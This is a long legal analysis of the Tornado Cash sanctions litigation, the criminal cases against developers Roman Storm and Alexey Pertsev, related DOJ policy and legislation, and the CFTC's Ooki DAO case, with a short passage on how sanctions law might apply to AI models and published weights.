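Soon after the first listing, someone used Tornado Cash to send 0.01 ether, then worth about $20, to each of hundreds of addresses, some of which belonged to celebrities. Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds* reported that there were more than 600 addresses. Nobody can refuse an Ethereum payment, so every American who received the ether held blocked property and was legally required to report it to OFAC.

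In guidance of 13 September 2022, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022), OFAC said its regulations "technically" applied to these deposits, but that it would not prioritise enforcement over late reports if the recipient had no other sanctions problem. This was a sensible response, though it left people in breach of a strict rule because of something a stranger had done.

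Law-abiding users with money still in the pools were worse off, because they needed a licence to withdraw it. To get one, they had to give OFAC the sending and receiving addresses, revealing the link they had used the mixer to hide. OFAC promised to treat applications favourably. The Lazarus Group could withdraw without a licence, because the pools still paid anyone who had a valid note.

The same guidance allowed Americans to copy, publish and teach the code, as long as they did not transact with Tornado Cash. OFAC was therefore trying to stop people from using the running copy, not to suppress the code as a text.

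### Two lawsuits

Six users sued Treasury in Texas in September 2022. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address. Coin Center sued in Florida a month later and, in its *Complaint* (2022), accused the Biden administration of criminalising a privacy tool.

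The Texas case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depended on the wording of IEEPA, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an "interest". Treasury had to defeat all three of the users' arguments, which were that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them.

It did so in the trial court, which ruled on the parties' motions without a trial. In *Order* (2023), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the founders, developers and DAO were an association, in the ordinary sense of people who combine for a common purpose. Together they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set relayers' compensation. The users objected that many token holders never voted. Pitman replied that many shareholders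 don't vote either, yet their company still exists.

Pitman found that the smart contracts were property because OFAC's own definition includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He reasoned that publishing and advertising the code amounted to a standing offer, which users accepted by making a deposit. The users who sued had compared a smart contract to a vending machine, and Pitman thought the comparison supported his reasoning, because a vending machine is also a standing offer. He found that the DAO had an interest in the smart contracts because it earned fees when people used relayers, which by the government's count they did in 84% of transactions.

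Pitman gave great deference to OFAC's reading of its own rules. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the long-standing practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes in *Loper Bright*. The three Fifth Circuit judges who then heard the users' appeal felt free to start from the word "property" itself.

### What the Fifth Circuit decided

In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that property must be capable of being owned, drawing on dictionaries from around the time of the statute, Supreme Court cases and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. Ownership includes the right to exclude others, and nobody can exclude anyone from the pools. Neither the developers nor Treasury can delete them or turn a user away.

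An abandoned car belongs to nobody, but it is still "capable" of being owned because somebody could tow it home and lock it in a garage. No one could do the equivalent with the pools.

Treasury argued that the pools fell within OFAC's definition anyway. Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list, from bank deposits to patents, is something a person can own, so the definition could not cover something nobody can own. He then examined the list's categories one at a time.

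A contract needs two parties, and a user who deals with an immutable program has no second party. The vending machine comparison failed because a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. If the developers ever made an offer to the public, they withdrew it when they gave up control in 2020.

The court also found that the pools were not "services". It took a service to involve human effort, and regarded the pools as a tool that does nothing until a user calls it. Treasury's remaining argument was that the organisation profited from the pools, much as an owner profits from a patent. But the fees came from the relayer registry, a separate and changeable contract that users could avoid. Treasury had also produced no evidence that any foreigner had locked up tokens to collect fees, or that the organisation itself received any fees.

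The court's answer about fees is the least convincing part of the opinion. If the organisation consists partly of its token holders, a payment to the token holders who vote looks like a payment to the organisation, and Pitman had found that Tornado Cash designed the scheme to produce this revenue. But winning this point would not have saved Treasury's listing, because people can profit from things that nobody owns. The users had compared the DAO to a power company that earns more in hot weather without owning the weather, and Pitman had replied that such a company does own its power stations. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the DAO can own the relayer registry, as the company owns its power stations, but it cannot own the pools.

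The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the pools. It acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving some uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's power, but said that only Congress could update the 1977 sanctions law.

The ruling does give the most protection to the programs that are hardest to stop, so a developer who expects launderers among the users has a reason to destroy the administrator's key. There was also a practical case for the listing, even if nobody could control the code. A pool hides a thief only among its other users, so scaring Americans away would leave fewer users and make stolen coins easier to trace. But this would harm honest users, and Treasury would still need a statute that allowed it. Sanctions on a program also fit poorly with OFAC's stated aim of changing behaviour rather than punishing, because a company can reform to get off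 the list but an immutable contract cannot change.

### Delisting, and the end of both cases

The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to Pitman with orders to rule for the users. On 21 March 2025, before he had done so, OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. Treasury attributed the removal to its review of "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

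The users disagreed because OFAC could put Tornado Cash back on the list the next day. *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) interprets the delisting as an attempt to avoid a judgment that might limit OFAC's discretion more widely. On 28 April Pitman sided with the users, holding the listing unlawful and barring the government from enforcing it (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025). He noted that officials had described the delisting as an exercise of "discretion" instead of accepting that the appeals court had required it.

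OFAC is barred from reimposing the same listing on Tornado Cash. A new listing limited to the website and the changeable contracts would raise questions that no appeals court has answered, including whether the organisation is an entity. The news headline *Tornado Cash Can't Be Sanctioned Again, Texas Judge Rules* therefore probably overstates the ruling.

In the Florida case, Judge T. Kent Wetherell upheld the listing in October 2023 and rejected Coin Center's argument that it violated the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* excerpts his ruling. Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which might have disagreed with the Fifth and given the Supreme Court a reason to take up the issue. After the delisting, both sides asked to end the case. On 3 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated Wetherell's ruling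 and ordered him to dismiss the suit, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. *Van Loon* is therefore the only appellate decision on the listing, and it binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The ruling did little for the people involved. The developers' criminal trials depended on other laws, and Semenov stayed on the sanctions list under his own name, as the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) noted. OFAC also kept two other mixers, Blender.io and Sinbad.io, on the list.

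### Software that somebody can change or switch off

If an administrator can rewrite or pause a smart contract, that person can shut others out, and the reasoning that protected the Tornado Cash pools no longer applies. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who make their contracts upgradeable may bring them back within OFAC's power. It also mentions legislation that requires DAOs to use upgradeable contracts, so some developers cannot choose immutability. Stablecoin issuers can't either, because the GENIUS Act requires them to be able to freeze coins. To sanction an upgradeable contract, OFAC would still have to show that a foreign person had an interest in it.

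OFAC might have done better with a narrower listing that named the website, the relayer registry and the governance contract but left out the pools. By the government's figure, that would have affected the route most withdrawals took. Users could still have dealt with the pools directly, but they would have needed another untraceable way to pay the network fee.

Unlike the pools, most commercial AI systems remain under their developer's control. The customer sends a request over the internet to a model on computers the developer owns or rents, and the developer can refuse the customer, retrain the model or shut it down. The customer and the developer also have a contract. If the developer is foreign and OFAC has grounds to list it, OFAC can list the company, and Americans must then stop paying for the model even if the list doesn't mention the model. An American developer has the same duty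 as Apple or Amazon to turn away listed customers.

Under the Fifth Circuit's definition, a service requires human effort, so a translation that a model produces in two seconds might not count as one, even if a customer paid for it. A court could avoid that odd result by considering the work of the company's staff who keep the model running and sell access to it. The Fifth Circuit had no such staff to consider, and it did not need the definition because it had already found that nobody could own the pools.

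### Published model weights

A closer comparison is with AI models whose developers publish the weights, the file of numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, the developer cannot recall it or stop a particular person from using it. If OFAC listed such a model by name, it would face the same problem it had with the pools, because a sanctioned hacker with a copy would keep using it while law-abiding Americans deleted theirs.

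But a copy of the weights does nothing until somebody runs it on a machine, and that person can delete the copy, alter it or refuse to answer a request. The pools have no such operator. If the Lazarus Group ran a published model on a rented American server, the rental would be an ordinary dealing with a listed party, and the hosting company would have to end it. Each running copy is clearly property, even if nobody controls all of them. OFAC could therefore act one by one against the people running a published model. This would be slow and would miss copies abroad, but it would not require the published model itself to be something a person can own.

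The publisher may also own a copyright in the model's weights. Many developers release weights under a licence with conditions, and Willett accepted that copyrights are property, but whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled. If it does, and OFAC listed a foreign publisher, an American business that used the model under the publisher's licence could be dealing in blocked property even though the file sat on its own computers. Someone who only kept or shared a copy would have a better defence, since OFAC let Americans copy and publish Tornado Cash's code while the sanctions were in force.

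## Criminal trials of the Tornado Cash developers

While Tornado Cash was under sanctions, OFAC let Americans copy and publish its code, but prosecutors in two countries charged the programmers who wrote it. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm on one conspiracy charge and could not agree on two others. Roman Semenov faces similar American charges and remained at large after Storm's verdict, according to Mayer Brown. Both sides at Storm's trial accepted that he had not laundered any money himself, so the case depended on how far someone who builds and runs a service is liable for what strangers do with it.

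### The three charges against Storm

US agents arrested Storm in August 2023. All three charges against him were for conspiracy, meaning an agreement to commit a crime. For each, prosecutors had to prove that he knew the agreement's purpose and meant to join it. His lawyers objected that he had never agreed to anything with a hacker, but prosecutors did not have to prove that he had, because they alleged an agreement among the founders.

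| Conspiracy | What the founders had to agree to do | What Storm had to know | Maximum sentence | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Carry out transactions that hide criminal money | That the money came from some crime and that the transactions would hide this | 20 years | Deadlocked |
| Unlicensed money transmitting | Run a business that sends criminal money | That the money came from a crime | 5 years | Guilty |
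| Sanctions | Deal with a sanctioned party | That doing so was unlawful | 20 years | Deadlocked |

The sanctions charge concerned money belonging to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group that was itself under US sanctions. The *Van Loon* ruling on the listing of Tornado Cash therefore did not resolve the charge.

### An "unlicensed" business that may have a licence

The charge that produced the conviction has a misleading name, because a business can count as "unlicensed" without lacking a licence. Section 1960, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1960*, punishes anyone who knowingly runs or owns all or part of an "unlicensed money transmitting business", and it defines that phrase in three alternative ways. Clause (A) covers a business that lacks a licence where state law makes that a crime, whether or not the defendant knew about the law. Clause (B) covers a business that has not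 registered with FinCEN. Clause (C) covers a business that "otherwise" involves sending money that the defendant knows came from a crime, or money intended to support one.

Suppose Nadia owns a fully licensed and registered remittance shop. A regular customer tells her that his cash comes from burglaries, and she wires it abroad anyway. She has complied with clauses (A) and (B), but under clause (C) she is running an "unlicensed" business. Her competitor Omar never applied for a licence and has only honest customers, so he may be guilty under (A) or (B) but not under (C). Under clause (C), prosecutors can ignore the licence because guilt depends on what the defendant knew about the money.

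Prosecutors originally charged Storm under both clauses (B) and (C) of section 1960, which rely on different definitions of the same activity. Clause (B) depends on the Bank Secrecy Act, FinCEN's regulations and, in practice, FinCEN's 2019 guidance. Clause (C) depends only on section 1960's own definition, which covers moving the public's money "by any and all means". Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev’s motion to dismiss* counts roughly four definitions in all. Coin Center, which had filed a brief supporting Storm, complained that a person facing prison should not have to guess which one applies.

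### The 2024 ruling on control

Before trial, Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges. He argued that a money transmitter must control the money, and that nobody controlled Tornado Cash's pools. Failla refused on 26 September 2024. She gave her reasons orally and said that she did not plan to publish a written opinion. At that stage a judge asks only whether the facts in the indictment would amount to a crime if they were true. Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2024) quotes Failla as saying that she could not "simply accept Mr. Storm's narrative".

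She held that section 1960 does not contain the word "control" and declined to add it. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, she found it enough for the defendant to have played some role in transferring funds. She also read FinCEN's 2019 guidance more narrowly than the crypto industry did. The guidance lists "total independent control" as one of four factors for classifying wallets, and she did not think that part applied to mixers.

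L33tz's *Tornado Cash* collects the everyday examples both sides used to try to explain the verb "transfer". Prosecutors pointed out that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, though neither controls what passes through it. The Blockchain Association, a trade group, argued that a delivery driver who takes charge of a restaurant's food and hands it to a customer transfers food, but someone who gives a hungry friend a lift to the restaurant does not.

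The prosecutors were right about the meaning of "transfer", but their examples imply that the manufacturer of a frying pan transfers heat, whereas section 1960 applies to people who run a business transferring funds for the public. The trade group's example doesn't fit Tornado Cash either, because the hungry friend keeps hold of her own dinner, while a user's ether leaves her wallet and sits in a pool until the pool pays it out. A better comparison might be a public locker whose builder has thrown away the master key. It isn't obvious that the builder "transfers" what people leave in the locker, especially if somebody else delivers the contents.

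Coin Center's main legal objection was that Failla had been inconsistent about which texts to apply. On money transmitting, she used the statute and set aside FinCEN's regulations. On sanctions, where Storm had invoked an exemption for "informational materials", Coin Center says she used OFAC's narrower regulation instead of the statute. Both choices hurt the defendant. Coin Center also argued that the Bank Secrecy Act imposes no obligations until the Treasury issues regulations under it, so Storm could not tell from the Act alone whether he had to register.

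That is a serious argument about clause (B). Coin Center conceded that the clause (C) charge might survive it, because clause (C) does not depend on the regulations, but added that clause (C) is harder to prove.

On 15 May 2025 prosecutors dropped clause (B). They said they were acting from "an abundance of caution" over the definition of a financial institution and would no longer call a witness from FinCEN, L33tz reported. Storm's lawyers had by then learned of the call in which FinCEN staff doubted that Samourai Wallet had to register, and they argued that prosecutors should have disclosed any similar material in Storm's case. Failla was unmoved and told them they had not persuaded her that custody was "as important as you say", according to The Rage.

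Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025) suggests that the Justice Department may now distinguish money transmitters that take custody of funds from those that don't. Someone who runs a service without custody would not have to register, identify customers or file suspicious activity reports, but would commit a crime by knowingly moving criminal money. Steptoe thinks most DeFi developers could accept that, since they don't want criminals on their platforms.

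One drawback of basing liability on knowledge is that an operator without AML duties doesn't have to look for criminals but can be prosecuted for carrying on after finding them. Operators who study where deposits come from are therefore at greater legal risk than those who don't. American courts limit this problem by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but lack of interest alone doesn't count as knowledge. Banks, by contrast, must look for criminals because of their AML duties.

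### Code as speech

Storm also argued that the First Amendment protects writing and publishing software. Failla answered that the "functional capability of code is not speech", following *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 appeals court decision about a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. That court accepted that code is speech but allowed Congress to regulate what the code makes a computer do.

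Coin Center says *Corley* is out of date. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a later dispute over the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions, neither the appeals court that decided *Corley* nor the Supreme Court asked whether the data was expressive enough to deserve protection. Coin Center concludes that judges should no longer separate the expressive and functional sides of code. But marketing staff read prescription data, whereas a mixer's users do not need to read its code. Coin Center also accepts that neither court explicitly overruled *Corley*, so a trial judge in New York had good reason to follow it.

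Failla's other answer was probably more important. She said that the laws punish financial crimes and that the case was not about speech just because Storm's acts included publishing. She rejected the "informational materials" argument for the same reason, since prosecutors had accused him of laundering money with a service, not of exporting a program. By this reasoning, someone who only published the Tornado Cash code would have a strong defence. But Storm had also run a website for Tornado Cash, paid for its infrastructure and promoted it, and the jury would hear about all of this.

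### The evidence at trial

The trial began in July 2025 and lasted about four weeks. Prosecutors told the jury that more than $1 billion in criminal money had passed through Tornado Cash and that Storm knew of many of the thefts that produced it. Their most damaging evidence concerned the hack of Ronin, a blockchain network used by the game Axie Infinity. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds* that hundreds of millions of dollars from that theft went through the mixer, and that Storm kept running the service after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the hack.

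The $1 billion is far less than the $7 billion that Treasury, when it imposed sanctions, said criminals had laundered through Tornado Cash. The defence maintained that most of the money in the pools had no link to crime.

Prosecutors also said that the three founders had cashed out more than $12 million in profit. Storm's lawyers said he had not profited from other people's use of the mixer. The two accounts probably differ because of TORN, the project's token, which the founders held. Prosecutors argued that improvements to the service raised demand for TORN.

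The two sides disagreed most sharply about safeguards. The developers had blocked visitors from some countries and added a tool from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that checked addresses against sanctions lists. Prosecutors called the tool "window dressing". It worked only on the website, and a thief could get past it by moving the coins to a new address before depositing them. An expert witness testified that Storm could have required users to register.

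Storm could not have added registration to the existing pools, which had been beyond anyone's control since 2020. He could have added it to the website, or built new pools that required it and steered users there. Either step would have lost him users, and those who valued privacy most might have used the old pools directly. The evidence about safeguards therefore had more to do with what Storm wanted than with what he could prevent, and a weak filter may look like either a sincere or a cynical attempt.

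Court documents later showed that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, had itself run a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 and earned fees from it, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm calls this a double standard. Chainalysis declined to comment to The Block. Running a relayer does seem closer to transmitting money than writing the software does, since the relayer submits the withdrawal itself. But clause (C) requires knowing that the money is criminal, and an ordinary relayer would rarely know this about a given withdrawal because the mixer hides which deposit is being paid out.

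### The verdict

The jury deliberated for nearly a week and asked the judge about tracing sanctioned money and whether the case belonged in New York. On 6 August 2025 it found Storm guilty of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and deadlocked on the other two charges.

Failla had already ruled that control was not an element of the offence, so jurors could have believed everything Storm said about the pools and still convicted him. The verdict therefore doesn't show that they rejected his argument that he had no control over who used the platform, although Mayer Brown infers this.

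The split is easier to explain by the different agreements the charges involved. A juror might have thought that the founders agreed to keep a business running while knowing that stolen money went through it, but doubted that they agreed to help thieves hide that money. One or two jurors may also have held out. Because a deadlock is not an acquittal, the government may retry the deadlocked charges.

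In March 2026 prosecutors said they would retry Storm on the laundering and sanctions charges, and asked for an October date. In August Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027. She has not sentenced Storm on the count he was convicted on, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

### Is it a crime to keep a service running?

Storm filed a motion for acquittal on 30 September 2025, asking Judge Failla to set the verdict aside. He argued that no rational juror could have found him guilty, even on the reading of the evidence most favourable to prosecutors. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) quotes Failla's earlier remark that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play". She heard more than three hours of argument on the motion in April 2026 and had not ruled by October.

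Part of the hearing concerned venue, since none of the founders lived in New York. According to Baydakova, in *No Acquittal For Storm Today*, prosecutors pointed to three people in the city: an investor, a lawyer who had written to the founders on behalf of a hacked exchange, and a hacker who had used Tornado Cash. The defence replied that the hacker had used the mixer to fund a wallet before his hack, not to launder what he stole. These links look weaker than the undercover purchases that tied Bitcoin Fog to Washington. But a defence win on venue might not end the case, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the government may usually retry a defendant in the correct district.

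The more important exchange was about what Storm had done to join a conspiracy. Prosecutors argued that once he knew criminals were using the service, almost anything he did to maintain or improve it helped them. Failla asked whether prosecutors meant that keeping the service running for all its users was a crime. Ben Arad, for the government, answered that Storm could have made it "less hospitable" to criminals or, at the very least, walked away.

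Arad's main example was the relayer registry that the project introduced in March 2022, which he said improved users' anonymity and increased demand for TORN. Failla asked whether the government claimed that the founders had designed the change to help criminals, or only that it had that unfortunate effect. She doubted there was evidence that they had designed it for that purpose. Arad also said that criminal deposits "dirtied" those of innocent users, because innocent users' money helped hide the stolen money.

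That last claim accurately describes how a mixer works, but it would make every honest user part of the concealment. It would also mean that once a thief arrived, an operator could not lawfully serve honest customers without excluding the thief, which the pools made impossible. Coin Center had raised a similar problem using the example of Linux, the free operating system, whose developers keep improving it even though they know Iran's government can run it. Prosecutors could reply that Linux developers do not run Iran's computers, whereas Storm operated part of the service that the hackers used.

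Storm's lawyers drew on *United States v. Falcone* (1940), in which the Supreme Court held that a seller who merely knows a buyer will use sugar for illegal distilling has not joined the buyer's conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. It distinguished the sugar cases partly because morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted product with an obvious potential for harm, and partly because the company had actively promoted the sales.

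A mixer falls somewhere between sugar and morphine. It is lawful and has honest uses, so knowing that criminals use it should not be enough for the laundering count. Prosecutors have a stronger case if they can show that Storm promoted the service to thieves or specifically sought their deposits. Arad said that Storm had wanted "all of that money", including the criminals' share, but wanting more customers of every kind is weak evidence of an agreement to help criminals.

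In a filing that April, the defence also cited a new Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers who pirated music. Although that case concerned civil liability for copyright infringement, it may help Storm on the counts where prosecutors must prove that he joined in other people's wrongdoing. It is less useful against section 1960(b)(1)(C), in which Congress expressly criminalised running a business that sends money the defendant knows to be criminal.

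### The Dutch case against Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam in August 2022, two days after the US first sanctioned Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

The defence had presented Tornado Cash as a neutral privacy tool that criminals abused and that its makers could no longer stop. The court reasoned that the makers were responsible for how the tool worked because it worked as they had designed it. The tool accepted deposits from anyone and did nothing to prevent laundering. In the court's view, Pertsev should have built in the power to act against abuse if he wanted to have it.

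The Dutch court thus held the immutability of the pools against him. In the American sanctions case, the government had lost because the founders had no power over the pools, and something that nobody can control cannot be owned. The Dutch court reasoned that the founders had chosen to give up that power and could not use the consequences of their choice as an excuse.

Dutch criminal law also makes intent easier to establish. A person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result can count as intending it, even without wanting it. A programmer who releases an anonymous mixer with no safeguards, knowing that thieves will probably use it, is much easier to convict under that test than under one that requires actual agreement.

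Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the Dutch courts released him from custody under electronic monitoring, which let him prepare his case from home. Judges in a Dutch criminal appeal can re-examine the facts as well as the law, so they can do more than check the reasoning about design for legal mistakes.

### Knowledge or design

Both theories fit the facts of Tornado Cash, because Storm and Pertsev designed the system and kept working on it while stolen money went through it. In other cases, only one may fit.

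Suppose Ines publishes an immutable mixer, announces it once and never looks at it again. A year later, a gang uses it to hide a ransom. The theory US prosecutors used against Storm would not make her liable, because she knows nothing about the gang and no longer operates anything. The Dutch court's reasoning might, because the mixer accepts the gang's coins exactly as she designed it to. Pertsev's conviction does not settle her case, since he was still involved when the thefts occurred, but the argument about design does not require continued involvement.

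Now suppose that Bram did not help write the mixer but runs a popular website for it. He reads that the gang is using the site and does nothing. An American prosecutor could charge him if running the site counts as transmitting. The Dutch argument about design does not apply to him, so a Dutch prosecutor would have to rely on what he knew and did.

Under the American theory, Bram can avoid liability by stopping, which is an advantage. Arad made the same point about Storm. Under the Dutch theory, Ines can't avoid liability once she has launched, but before then she can add safeguards or keep the code to herself. It may be fairer to ask people to take care while they still can. But Pertsev had no statute specifying how much screening a mixer needed, and a mixer that requires users to identify themselves is a different product. If every mixer must have a gatekeeper, a legislature should enact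 that requirement before anyone goes to prison for violating it.

### What the Justice Department said in 2025

On 7 April 2025, three months before Storm's trial, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum, *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. He told prosecutors to stop charging crypto defendants under section 1960(b)(1)(A) and (B) unless the defendant knew of the licensing or registration rule and broke it wilfully. He also said that the Justice Department would no longer target exchanges or mixers for the "acts of their end users". White & Case's *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* notes that the memorandum made exceptions for cases within the Department's priorities, which include hacking, terrorism and drug cartels.

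Either half of that policy could apply to Storm's case, because his alleged crime consisted of the acts of end users, who were North Korean hackers. The New York prosecutors reviewed the case with Blanche's office. In a letter quoted by Axios' *Tornado Cash developer prosecution proceeds* (2025), they told the court that the prosecution was consistent with the memorandum's "letter and spirit".

Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Department's Criminal Division, went further in a speech later in August, after the verdict. He said that "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime" and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He also said the Department would not approve new charges under clause (C) against a third party if the software was truly decentralised, did nothing but automate transactions between users,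 and left nobody else with custody and control of users' assets.

This is a useful concession because it is narrower than Failla's reading of the statute, under which control is irrelevant. But it applied only to new charges, so it did not cover Storm. Galeotti also said that other charges might be appropriate if there was criminal intent, and that prosecutors would look at everything a person did and every service he provided. Frank Corva, in Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, concluded that prosecutors would still charge Storm and the Samourai founders today.

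Corva is probably right about Samourai, whose founders ran the server that every mix depended on. Storm's case is less clear. The pools easily meet Galeotti's conditions, but prosecutors would argue that the service also included a website, relayers and a token, some of which its founders controlled. Developers also can't enforce the policy in court. The usual time limit for a federal charge is five years, so a later administration could prosecute a developer in 2030 for conduct in 2026.

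### The CLARITY Act

Only Congress can give developers firmer protection. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill regulating crypto markets, which includes language from an older proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act. That language is meant to ensure that developers and service providers who cannot control users' crypto-assets do not count as money transmitters merely for writing software, supplying tools that let people hold their own keys, or helping to run a blockchain network.

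Such a rule would add to the statute the control test that Failla refused to read into it. How much it would have helped Storm depends on which law it amends. An exemption from FinCEN registration alone would duplicate what prosecutors conceded when they dropped clause (B). To prevent another conviction like his, the rule would also have to narrow section 1960's definition of money transmitting. Prosecutors could still charge a developer with conspiring to launder money or violate sanctions, but those charges would require stronger proof of intent.

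The argument against the provision is that it would remove a charge prosecutors can use against operators who knowingly handle stolen money but never hold the keys. Samourai's founders, for example, would have a good claim to the exemption. If the definition of control covered the power to refuse a transaction as well as the power to spend the money, the law would still apply to people like them, and someone who only publishes code would still be protected. That definition would be harder to draft, because the owner of any website can refuse a visitor.

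The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one. Storm's retrial is due to begin less than four months after the current Congress ends.

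## Ooki DAO and control over decentralised finance

The criminal case against Storm depended on what he knew. A regulator enforcing registration and customer-check rules often does not have to prove what the defendant knew, but it still needs a person or organisation to sue. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar trading, sued Ooki DAO, whose founders had expected it to be out of regulators' reach.

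### From a company to a DAO

From 2019 bZeroX, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran a trading protocol on Ethereum. (A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together provide a financial service.) Customers used it to bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. Suppose Petra expects ether to rise, so she puts up $1,000, borrows $2,000 from a pool funded by other users, and holds $3,000 of ether. If the price rises by 10%, she makes $300, or 30% of her own money, and if it falls by 10%, she loses the same amount.

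According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), the company ran a website for the protocol, charged fees and held "administrator keys" that let it rewrite the contracts, pause trading and direct the funds inside them. People who lent to the pool received tokens with voting rights. In August 2021 the company handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders could use the keys by voting. Trading continued as before, and the fees went into the DAO's treasury.

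According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), the founders advertised the move as a way to avoid US commodities law. The judge later cited this apparent motive as a reason to expect more violations and to impose a permanent injunction.

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner for $250,000 and sued the DAO. It accused the DAO of offering leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered futures commission merchant (a broker that takes orders for futures), and having no customer identification programme. The last is an AML charge. CFTC rules require these brokers to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, so the DAO had to comply if it was acting as one.

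### Service through a chat box

A plaintiff must deliver the court papers to the defendant, a step called service. Ooki DAO had no office or directors, and most of its voters were anonymous. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its members' online forum. Judge William Orrick granted the CFTC's request to accept this as service.

Four crypto organisations, including the DeFi Education Fund and the investment firm Paradigm, objected to the method of service as amici, outsiders allowed to submit arguments. Orrick had the CFTC serve the two founders as well, since they held tokens, and in December 2022 he confirmed that the DAO had received proper notice. He found evidence that it knew about the case and said that any failure to appear would be a "strategic decision". Otherwise, a group could have avoided lawsuits by not having an address.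 The method is harder to defend if a judgment could later be enforced against individual token holders, some of whom may never have visited the forum.

Orrick also had to decide whether the DAO was an entity the law could punish. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. Under both California and federal law, an unincorporated association is roughly a group of people who join by consent for a common purpose. Orrick held that the CFTC's description of token holders governing the protocol together met both definitions. Like most shareholders in a company, someone who bought the token on an exchange could object that he had never agreed to anything with the other holders.

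### The default judgment

The DAO never appeared, and on 8 June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment against it. He ordered it to pay $643,542, the standard maximum of $214,514 for each of the three charges, and to take down its website, which he thought might be the only way to make the injunction work. The order also imposed permanent trading and registration bans on the DAO and extended to companies hosting its website or registering its domain name (CFTC, 2023). The CFTC called the ruling "precedent-setting" and a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law by adopting a DAO, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023).

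The Ooki DAO ruling is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment, in which the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts are true. FATF notes that the ruling carries limited weight. The court did hear opposing legal arguments, since the amici opposed the CFTC twice and their lawyers attended a hearing. But they disputed only one factual point, whether the votes gave token holders control of the protocol, and Judge Orrick answered that the voters controlled the keys. Nobody cross-examined a witness about how the votes worked in practice.

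That gap matters because FATF believes the founders kept effective control through their own tokens. If they did, Ooki DAO was run more by its two founders than by its community, and the CFTC could have treated the protocol as still theirs. A contested trial would have had to establish who controlled it.

### Who answers for a vote?

The judgment was against the DAO only. In the 2022 settlement, however, the CFTC had treated people who voted with their tokens as members of the association, and members of such an association can be personally liable for its debts. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from taking part in governance.

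Suppose Jonas owns $50 of tokens and votes for a proposal to check customers' identities, but the proposal fails. Maria owns $5 million of tokens and never votes. Under the CFTC's theory, Jonas is a member of the DAO and Maria is not, although her votes could have passed the proposal.

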